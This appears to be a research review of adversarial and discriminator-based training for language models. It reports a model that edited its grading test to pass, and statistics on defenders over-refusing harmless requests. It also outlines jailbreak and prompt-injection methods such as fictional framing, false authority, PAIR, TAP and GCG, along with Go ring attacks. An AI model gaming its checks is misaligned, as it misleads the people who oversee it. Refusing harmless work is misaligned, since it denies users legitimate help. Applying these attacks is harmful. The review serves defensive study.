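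The third task had a deliberately flawed check. Qwen2.5-3B had to combine three or four numbers to reach a target and return two files, its solution and the test that would grade it, so it could pass by editing the test. With the test result as the only reward, the model soon edited the test instead of doing the arithmetic. VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, with cheating at about 1%, though cheating rose temporarily around step 30. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to recognize it as the model's work.

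The low final rate is surprising because o4-mini, the model that wrote the demonstrations, cheated in 10% of them. Under the original GAN's formula for the optimal discriminator, a cheating answer scores $0.1/(0.1+h)$, where $h$ is the share of cheating among the model's answers in the discriminator's batch. At $h=0.5$, cheating scores 0.17 and honest work 0.64. But at $h=0.05$, cheating scores 0.67 and honest work 0.49, so an optimal discriminator would reward the model for cheating more, until its cheating rate reached 10%.

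The stored answers may have prevented this. Suppose the model now cheats 5% of the time, but half the batch comes from an earlier period when it cheated 40% of the time. Then $h$ is 0.225, and cheating scores 0.31 while honest work scores 0.54. This is only a possible explanation, because the ablations in *Right in the Right Way* examine the form of the reward, the KL penalty and the discriminator's input, and don't separate the effects of the four stabilizing measures.

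Multiplying the two rewards was important for the flawed check. When Damani and colleagues added them instead, a cheating answer kept its full point for passing the test even if the discriminator gave it zero. In program repair, multiplying and adding worked about equally well, because small edits raised the discriminator's score without making correctness harder to achieve.

The discriminator's input also affected training. In the story task, the discriminator normally received only short descriptions of plot, style and tone, written by another model. When it received the full stories instead, it relied heavily on their length. The generator's stories then swung between long and short, and its reward from the judge was lower. This is a fairly clear case of oscillation in language-model training, and hiding story length from the discriminator fixed it. Damani and colleagues say their engineering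 work reduced instability but did not eliminate it.

### Stored samples, clipping and extra steps

Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, tested stored samples in isolation. They kept the distillation method of Chi and colleagues but drew half of each discriminator batch from a pool of 4,096 earlier comparisons between teacher and student. The batch size didn't change, and the student still learned only from its latest answers. The pool held comparisons from only the previous 16 steps, in an adversarial phase of about 750 steps.

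The pool improved the score in all 24 combinations of two students, three judge models and four test sets. The average gain was 1.0 to 2.0 points, depending on the student and the judge. The 24 results overlap too much to count as independent tests, but Ma and colleagues trained each version from three random seeds, which makes this better evidence than most of the ablations above. In one run, they also tracked how often the discriminator scored the teacher's answer above the student's. Its accuracy fell below 50%, which is worse than chance, at six points in training without the pool and at one with it.

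Their theory explains what the pool changes. If $\tau(y)$ is the teacher's probability of giving answer $y$, and $q(y)$ the probability of $y$ among the student answers that the discriminator trains on, the best possible score is

$$D^*(y) = \log\frac{\tau(y)}{q(y)} + \text{constant}$$

In their example, the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and B 20%, and the student currently does the reverse. A then scores 2.77 above B. If half of the batch comes from earlier students that gave both answers equally often, the gap shrinks to 2.01, so one unusual batch has less influence on the reward. With only two possible answers, however, GRPO would compute the same advantages from either gap, because it divides by the standard deviation. Stored samples can help only by changing the order of the scores or their relative spacing, which takes at least three different answers.

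Clipping the reward has weaker support. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained a discriminator on expert solutions to score each token of a written solution. They limited each token's reward to a fixed range, kept the 50 most recent batches in a buffer and updated the discriminator three times for each policy update. A 3-billion-parameter model solved 58% of a set of school mathematics problems without clipping, and between 52% and 58% with five different clipping ranges. They conclude that clipping is secondary once the other measures are in place. Their ablations don't vary the number of discriminator steps, so the value of the extra steps is unknown.

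Changing the labels made a large difference. If every expert solution counts as good and every solution from the policy as bad, the discriminator can succeed by recognizing the expert's style. Fanconi and colleagues therefore also counted the policy's solutions as good when they reached the expert's answer. In a test on another 3-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy from 31% to 56% and the correlation between the reward and correctness from 0.18 to 0.47. Like hiding the length of a story, relabelling correct solutions removes an easy distinction that has nothing to do with quality.

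More detailed feedback was often less stable. Qwen2.5-7B solved 85.8% of the school problems when trained with a single score at the end of each solution, 78.8% with a score every 15 tokens, and 38.4% with a score for every token. The last result is far below the 70.1% from plain supervised training. Detailed scores can work when paired with another training signal. In *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (2025), a co-trained discriminator scores logically complete stretches of reasoning, and a check of the final answer supplies a second reward. Two distilled models trained this way scored 7.3 and 10.0 points higher than reinforcement learning baselines on a competition mathematics test.

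### What matters when no gradient flows

Unlike an image generator, the language models above do not learn from the discriminator's gradient. GRPO uses only the differences among the scores of a model's own answers to a prompt. A discriminator can therefore tell the teacher's answers from the student's almost perfectly and still be useful, as long as it ranks the student's answers sensibly. In the run that Ma and colleagues tracked, the discriminator averaged about 90% accuracy.

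How strong a discriminator can safely become also depends on how the algorithm turns scores into rewards. Suppose four correct answers get raw scores of −8, −7, −6 and −5. Chi and colleagues use the raw scores and divide by their standard deviation, which gives advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as for scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4. VARL first converts each score to a probability, so all four rewards are below 0.007. Its version of GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the differences stay tiny. A wrong answer earns 0, so the reward for being correct nearly disappears too. This may be why VARL needs its 80% threshold while the distillation methods work without one, although an optimizer that adapts its step size would partly offset the shrunken rewards.

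*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) recommends a bounded reward for similar reasons, but subtracts the score of a reference answer before applying the same S-shaped curve. A policy that starts as a copy of the reference model therefore begins near the steepest part of the curve, where it learns fastest, and the reward levels off only as the policy improves. VARL's reward, by contrast, is on the flat part of the curve whenever the discriminator is confident that the model wrote the answers.

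Overfitting remains a concern with or without a gradient. A discriminator that has memorized the teacher's answers can still score every student answer below them, but its ranking of the student's answers may be close to arbitrary. Thanh-Tung and colleagues' argument about memorized pictures also applies here, since a long answer from the student will almost never match the teacher's word for word.

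### A KL penalty is not a gradient penalty

The KL penalty resembles a gradient penalty in that both hold a model back, but it restrains the producer, while a gradient penalty restrains the scorer. A short inequality shows how the two would divide the work. Suppose the learned reward $R$ and the true reward $R^*$ both satisfy the Lipschitz condition with constant $K$, and $R$ is exactly right about some reference answer $y_0$. Then for any other answer,

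$$|R(y)-R^*(y)| \le 2K\,\|y-y_0\|$$

A gradient penalty makes $K$ smaller, and restraining the producer keeps the distance small.

A KL penalty limits this distance only loosely, because it measures changes in token probabilities. In the flawed-check task, Damani and colleagues trained models on the test result alone, with $\beta$ at 0, 0.001 and 0.01, and the cheating rate stayed above 96% at all three settings. They point out that a cheating answer can reuse most of the tokens and patterns of an honest one, so it adds little to the KL penalty. If honest attempts succeed 20% of the time and cheating always does, the formula for the optimal policy lets the odds of cheating grow by a factor of $e^{0.8/\beta}$, which is $e^{80}$ at $\beta = 0.01$. To keep the odds from more than tripling, $\beta$ would have to be about 0.73, or 73 times the strongest value in the experiment.

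A gradient penalty might not have fixed the problem either. It limits how sharply a score can change, but a scorer that adds a little for every extra sentence already has a gentle slope everywhere, and a model can still exploit it by writing more. The frozen discriminator of Chi and colleagues apparently had a similar weakness. Correcting a steady bias like this takes new examples.

It is unclear whether anyone has tested a Lipschitz-type penalty on a language reward model. *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) applies the WGAN-GP penalty to a discriminator that serves only as a reward for reinforcement learning. The penalty is therefore usable when the producer receives no gradient from the discriminator, but the work is outside language. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses a penalty that, like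 a KL penalty, restrains the producer rather than the reward model. It steers the policy during training towards flat regions, where the reward model tends to be more accurate. It did better than a KL penalty in several experiments and prevented a model from hacking its judge on mathematics problems.

Two other approaches restrain the scorer without limiting its slope. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) compresses what the reward model retains about an answer, to filter out features unrelated to people's preferences. The idea is similar to showing VARL's discriminator a summary of each story. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) discusses penalties on the squared reward, which keep the scores small.

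A direct test looks feasible for some penalties. $R_1$ and $R_2$ need gradients only at existing answers, and these could be computed with respect to the token embeddings. WGAN-GP and the path penalty need points between two answers, which are hard to define when the answers differ in length. Spectral normalization of the weight matrices does not by itself bound the slope of a language model, because the standard attention layer multiplies its inputs with one another. The main measurement in any such test would be how well the reward model ranks answers that the policy learns to write only later in training.

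## Adversarial training: how defenders fare against attacks they never met

Mode collapse, as described so far, comes from a generator that changes while the discriminator stays fixed. It can also occur when the discriminator is too small, even if it is well regularized and retrained to its optimum after every generator update. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) proved in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* that even the best discriminator with a limited number of weights can fail to distinguish real data from the output of a generator that covers only a small part of that data.

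### What a small discriminator cannot see

The proof uses a distance that depends on the available discriminators. For a set $\mathcal F$ of discriminators, the distance between the real distribution $\mu$ and the generated one $\nu$ is the largest difference in average score that any of them can find:

$$d_{\mathcal F}(\mu,\nu)=\max_{D\in\mathcal F}\big|\mathbb E_{x\sim\mu}[D(x)]-\mathbb E_{x\sim\nu}[D(x)]\big|$$

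If $\mathcal F$ contains every function with values between 0 and 1, the distance is zero only when the distributions are the same. If it contains only networks with $p$ weights, the distance can be close to zero even for very different distributions.

A generator that outputs only a fixed list of $m$ pictures, drawn at random from the real distribution, can fool many discriminators at once. For a single discriminator chosen in advance, the average score on the list differs from the average on all real pictures by more than $\epsilon$ with probability at most $2e^{-2m\epsilon^2}$. For $N$ discriminators, the probability that any of them shows such a difference is at most $2Ne^{-2m\epsilon^2}$. This bound is below 1 when $m$ exceeds $\ln(2N)/(2\epsilon^2)$, so some list of that length fools all of them. Since $\ln N$ grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights $p$, the list needs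 only about $p\log(p/\epsilon)/\epsilon^2$ pictures, up to a constant.

A discriminator with a million 16-bit weights can compute at most $2^{16{,}000{,}000}$ different functions. A list of about 555 million pictures is then enough to keep the average output of every such discriminator within 0.1 of its average over all real pictures. There are vastly more possible photographs than that, and a much shorter list may be enough in practice. More real training pictures would not help the discriminator, because it is limited by its size. A discriminator of unlimited size could memorize the list and never be wrong.

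Arora and colleagues also proved that a mixture of a similar number of simple generators forms an approximate equilibrium with a discriminator that outputs 1/2 everywhere. In the ideal theory, that output means the generator has matched the data. But at this approximate equilibrium, the generator may still be missing most of the data, even though both players can gain almost nothing by changing.

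The theorem shows that such an equilibrium exists, but not that training reaches one. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, looked for evidence with a test based on the birthday paradox. Among 23 people, two probably share a birthday, even though there are 365 possible birthdays. Similarly, if a generator can produce $N$ equally likely pictures, a batch of about $\sqrt N$ has a good chance of containing a duplicate. Arora and Zhang used a program to pick the 20 most similar pairs in each batch, then checked those pairs by eye for duplicates.

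A standard GAN trained on more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities produced duplicates in at least half of all batches of 400. Arora and Zhang estimated that it could produce at most about $400^2 = 160{,}000$ different faces, or about 115,000 by the exact formula. The duplicates were not copies of training photographs, so the GAN had not just memorized its data. A GAN trained on small pictures of objects did worse on some classes. Batches of 50 cars were enough for a duplicate, which suggests about 2,500 different cars, fewer than the 6,000 in the dataset.

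Variety also grew almost in proportion to the size of the discriminator before levelling off, much as the theorem suggests, though Arora and Zhang call this a crude first test. The GAN's design also mattered. With a discriminator of roughly the same size, a design with an extra network that maps pictures back to noise needed batches of 1,000, which implies about a million faces. *High Diversity Attribute Guided Face Generation with GANs* (2018) used a version of the test with automatic face recognition and estimated about 60,000 faces for a GAN trained on 20,000 photographs.

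### Three families of attack

In adversarial training of language models, the attacker acts as the discriminator. It searches for cases where the defender's behaviour differs from what it should be, and the defender learns to remove those differences. The counting argument for GANs does not carry over, but a good result is ambiguous in both settings. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that a small distance in a GAN can mean that the distributions are close or that the discriminators are too weak to tell them apart. Similarly, a low attack success rate can mean that the defender is robust or that the attacker never searches where the defender is weak.

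Suppose there are three families of attack: fictional framings, false claims of authority and unusual text formats. The attacker has collapsed onto fiction, so the defender trains only on that. These figures are invented:

| Measure of attack success | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction (inside the loop) | 60% | 5% |
| False authority | 50% | 40% |
| Unusual formats | 40% | 38% |
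| Average of the three families | 50% | 28% |
| An attacker that picks the best family | 60% | 40% |
| One attempt from each family, if independent | 88% | 65% |

The developers see the twelvefold improvement in the first row, but an attacker who can try all three attack families still succeeds in about two thirds of attempts (last row).

The attacker would gain a lot by switching to false authority, so this is not an equilibrium. But a collapsed attacker rarely samples the other attack families, so the curves may stay flat for a long time.

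The harm a narrow attacker does depends on how well the defender's training generalizes to other attacks. In the table, the success rate of false-authority attacks fell ten points even though they did not appear in training. If it had fallen 45 points, the attacker's lack of variety would be little cause for concern. Only tests with attacks from outside the training loop can distinguish these cases. Those tests also need a control to confirm that each attack works against some model, because every defender looks good against an attack that has never worked.

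*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (October 2026) includes such a control. Coding agents rewrote attack and defence programs for simulated robots over eight generations, without training any model's weights. In the humanoid experiment, the researchers also ran each attack against an undefended robot and excluded attacks that did not disrupt it. In the driving experiment, the car reached its goal in 18 of 40 matches, timed out in 16 and crashed in 6. That experiment had no such control, so it is hard to know how many of the 18 successes were due to the defence. All 40 matches were also against attackers from the same run.

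### GPT-5.6 at increasing distances from its training

The most extensive tests outside the training loop concern GPT-5.6, a production model that OpenAI trained partly on attacks from GPT-Red, its prompt injection attacker. Wallace and colleagues sorted GPT-Red's attacks by how often they succeeded against a defender over several trials. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out all agentic coding tasks, in which a model works on software with many tools, and one dataset from each kind of task, such as web search.

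GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks on these held-out sets. Some of the failures are grading errors or ambiguous cases, but a large share of the attacks in the hardest set presumably still worked. The repair did carry over, but it was far from complete even against attacks by the same attacker.

Other results look much better. GPT-5.6 resisted attacks that imitate the defender's own reasoning 95.9% of the time, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1, which had no training against strong automated attackers. However, GPT-Red uses such attacks heavily, so they weren't new to GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues also had GPT-Red create new attacks on each model in scenarios from a 2025 red-teaming competition, and let it test drafts. Fewer than 4% of its attempts on GPT-5.6 succeeded. None of the attacks that people had written for that competition worked on GPT-5.6, though the grader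 wrongly counted one as a success.

GPT-5.6 resisted all of the human attacks, even though their origin was the furthest from its training. This is less surprising given that people wrote the attacks for earlier models and could not adjust them to GPT-5.6. GPT-Red had also already proved more effective than these human attackers against GPT-5.1. The human attacks may have been easy to resist despite being unfamiliar, so the perfect score is little evidence of how GPT-5.6 would fare against skilled people with time to study it.

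The 4% figure is more informative because GPT-Red could adapt within an attempt. But GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5, so it could not have learned GPT-5.6's particular weaknesses through reinforcement learning. A stricter test would continue GPT-Red's training against the finished GPT-5.6, or train a new attacker from scratch.

### Attackers that adapt to the finished defender

In 2025, Milad Nasr and colleagues found that attackers can defeat many published defences by adapting to them. Paulus and colleagues therefore tested AdvGame's defenders with three methods that attack the finished model. Two of them, PAIR and TAP, use a language model to rewrite a request repeatedly in response to the target's replies. The third, GCG, uses the target's gradients to search for a string of text that is usually nonsensical. Paulus and colleagues also gave AdvGame's own attacker ten attempts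 per request. The table shows attack success in percent.

| Attack | Qwen, original | Qwen, Self-RedTeam | Qwen, AdvGame | Llama, original | Llama, Self-RedTeam | Llama, AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 45.0 | 37.2 | 7.2 | 42.5 | 23.7 | 9.1 |
| TAP | 48.8 | 40.3 | 10.0 | 49.0 | 34.5 | 12.8 |
| GCG | 61.6 | 23.4 | 25.3 | 42.8 | 25.3 | 24.4 |
| AdvGame's attacker | 55.6 | 40.9 | 11.3 | 34.4 | 15.9 | 9.7 |

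AdvGame cut the success rate of PAIR and TAP attacks by 74% to 84%, although neither method was part of its training. This is good evidence that the defence covers more than one particular model's attacks. It reduced the success rate of GCG attacks less, by 59% for Qwen and 43% for Llama, and did no better against them than Self-RedTeam, which it beat easily on everything else.

GCG is a more demanding test because it needs access to the model's weights, which may explain part of the gap. But that doesn't explain why AdvGame's large lead over Self-RedTeam disappeared. A simpler explanation is that AdvGame's attacker wrote only readable text, so however skilled it became, it gave the defender no extra practice against nonsense strings. Paulus and colleagues deliberately limited the attacker to readable text, reasoning that a separate filter can catch text so unlike language.

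One of AdvGame's results on fixed attacks fits the three-family example even better. On WildJailbreak, whose plain requests AdvGame used as starting points, attack success against the Llama defender fell from 58.6% to 6.4%. On Do Anything Now, a collection of prompts that people had shared online, it fell only from 49.3% to 42.0%. Attack success against the Qwen defender on the same collection fell from 36.3% to 10.3%, so the weakness is not inherent in the method. The Llama defender's smaller improvement may be another consequence of the Llama attacker being the weaker of the two.

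AdvGRPO's defender had trouble with the same benchmark. Before co-training, 39.3% of these attacks succeeded. That fell to 25.7% after training with the smaller attacker and to 24.0% after training with one twice the size. The larger attacker had made a clear difference on WildJailbreak, but it made almost none here. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that their attacker's narrow set of framings may be responsible. That would explain the pattern, since a larger attacker that still hides every request in a thriller makes the attacks harder but not much more varied. These were single runs, though, and other runs of the same system varied by about six points on this benchmark.

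The researchers propose adding varied jailbreaks from outside sources to the defender's training, which would help even if the attacker kept producing a narrow range of attacks. The benchmark would then no longer test unfamiliar attacks, and they would need a new one.

### Nine rounds of repair in Go

The game of Go offers a longer record of repeated attacks on defenders that keep learning. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced an attacker trained against a frozen copy of KataGo, a program far stronger than any human player. The attacker lost to human amateurs but won 97% of its games against KataGo. It led KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group and then captured the ring, a danger KataGo did not detect until too late.

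KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions of this kind, and the program soon stopped losing to the original attacker. After the attacker trained further, it was winning again, though each percentage point of win rate took more computation than before. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* left open whether attacks would eventually require too much computation if KataGo had much more of this training.

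Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested KataGo again in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, after it had received more than twice as much of this training. Their new version of the ring attack won 65% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, many times more than it needs for superhuman play. According to *Beyond the Board*, the team's account for a wider audience, the figure fell to 27% with sixteen times as much search. A second attack, unrelated to rings, led KataGo to give away two stones for no reason and won 91% of games at a lower search level. The developer added both attacks to the training data, but another ring attack then won 56% of games, even at the highest search level.

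These repairs relied on hand-picked positions. Tseng and colleagues also automated the whole process. In each of nine rounds, the defender played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then trained against the improved defender. Each defender quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the attacker it had just trained against.

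In this run, the final Go attacker still won 42% of games against the final defender at the highest search level. A new attacker, which had never played against the intermediate defenders, won 81% at a lower search level after using less than 5% of the defender's training computation. Cross-play would not have revealed this weakness. Later defenders beat all earlier attackers, and later attackers beat earlier defenders, so neither side was cycling. The GPT-Red experiments produced a similar pattern for the attacker.

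The nine rounds made a successful attack harder but did not rule one out. With eight times as much search, the new attacker's win rate dropped to 4%, whereas the original attack had carried over easily from low to high search.

All nine attackers and the new one used some form of ring, varying its size, its position and the stones inside it. To a person these are minor variations, and a beginner can learn to defend against all of them from a short explanation. The program seems to have learned each variation separately. This casts doubt on the assumption in the three-family example that training on a family of attacks protects against at least that family.

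Go should also be an easier case than language. An attacker has only a limited number of legal moves, the program's average play is far better than a person's, and defending well never conflicts with playing well. Tseng and colleagues ruled out KataGo's convolutional design as the explanation for the weakness by training a program that used a transformer instead, the type of network that language models use. A ring attack still beat it in 78% of games. They suspect self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only opponents similar to itself never has to learn what those opponents miss.

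A later experiment on much simpler games supports this suspicion. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) studied similar self-play programs in games where the right move can be calculated, including Chomp, in which players take turns biting squares off a grid. On one board, a program reached 487 positions that were lost against correct play, but it won from 15 of them (about 3%) because its opponent, the same program, missed the winning reply. On a larger board, this happened in 21 of 484 positions (about 4%). In these few cases, training rewarded a player for getting into a losing position.

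### Attacking the activations

Finding the attacks was by far the most expensive part of the nine rounds, at 18 times the computation of the repairs. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest methods that do not need a complete attack. In latent adversarial training, the inner search changes the model's activations, the lists of numbers that pass from one layer to the next, and leaves the input alone. Split the network into its first layers $f_1$ and the remaining layers $f_2$. The objective is then

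$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f_2(f_1(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

This is the formula of Mądry and colleagues with the disturbance $\delta$ moved inside the network. The embedding attacks described at the beginning are the special case in which $f_1$ only looks up each token's embedding. Stephen Casper and colleagues proposed the method in 2024 as a defence against unforeseen failures.

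Attacks that look very different as text may have similar effects inside the model. Suppose a model refuses a request whenever an internal score is below zero, and a plainly harmful request scores −1. A fictional framing adds 1.6 to the score, a claim of authority adds 1.4 and an unusual format adds 1.2, so all three attacks succeed. A defender trained on fiction can learn to recognize stories and subtract 1.6 from their scores, which doesn't stop the other two attacks. A defender trained against every internal shift of up to 2 has to push the harmful request's score below −2. The attacks then raise it to at most −0.4, −0.6 and −0.8, so all three fail, even though the training included none of them.

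The size of the shift is hard to choose, because a strong attack can exceed a small one, while too large a shift trains the defender to resist internal states that no text could produce and may make it less useful. A harmless request has to withstand shifts in the other direction, so in the example it must score above 2. If the first layers represent a harmless and a harmful request almost identically, the defender cannot meet both requirements unless training also moves those representations apart. An attack that acts on another part of the network may evade the defense entirely.

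Tseng and colleagues did not try the method on Go. It would at least make the search require less computation, but even if the loss were low under these artificial disturbances, researchers would still need to test against real attacks.

### What the protection costs

A defender that learns to refuse anything unusual will resist many attacks, including some it never saw in training, but it will also refuse harmless requests. The table gives scores before and after training, and higher is better in every column. The first two columns show how often the model helps with harmless requests that look like attacks (WildJailbreak) or merely sound harmful (XSTest). The others measure general knowledge and instruction following.

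| Defender | WildJailbreak, harmless | XSTest | MMLU | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, AdvGame | 100.0 → 94.4 | 82.4 → 81.2 | 71.8 → 71.8 | 29.4 → 30.7 |
| Llama, AdvGame | 98.8 → 69.9 | 84.4 → 88.0 | 69.3 → 69.1 | 28.2 → 26.4 |
| Llama, Self-RedTeam | 98.8 → 72.8 | 84.4 → 75.6 | 69.3 → 64.8 | 28.2 → 22.3 |
| Qwen, AdvGRPO (larger attacker) | 99.2 → 88.8 | 95.6 → 93.6 | 73.5 → 73.3 | 31.3 → 31.3 |

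Only the changes within a row are comparable, because the same untrained Qwen model scored 82.4 on XSTest in one group's evaluation and 95.6 in the other's.

General ability suffered little in AdvGame and AdvGRPO. The Llama version of Self-RedTeam lost more, with its score on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general helpfulness, falling from 29.9 to 13.1. For the other systems, over-refusal is the larger problem, and it varies greatly with the kind of request. AdvGame's Llama defender became slightly more willing to answer the short questions of XSTest, but it refused almost a third of harmless requests in elaborate wrapping, apparently because it had learned to treat the wrapping as a sign of harm. A developer who checked only XSTest would have missed these refusals, so the side effects of adversarial training need tests outside the training loop as much as its benefits do.

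Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on the share of requests that are harmful. Suppose 100 of 10,000 elaborately worded requests are harmful. At the benchmark rates, the original Llama model would help with about 59 of the harmful requests and the AdvGame defender with 6. But the defender would refuse 2,980 harmless requests, compared with 119 for the original model, or about 55 additional refusals for each harmful answer it prevents. If half of the requests were harmful, it would prevent nearly two harmful answers for each additional refusal.

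Wallace and colleagues say they measured over-refusal in GPT-5.6 but give no figure. Over-refusal is less likely in their setting because a defender that refuses to work gets no reward. The defender could still become too wary of legitimate instructions in the files and web pages it reads, and a benchmark that counts refused questions would not detect that.
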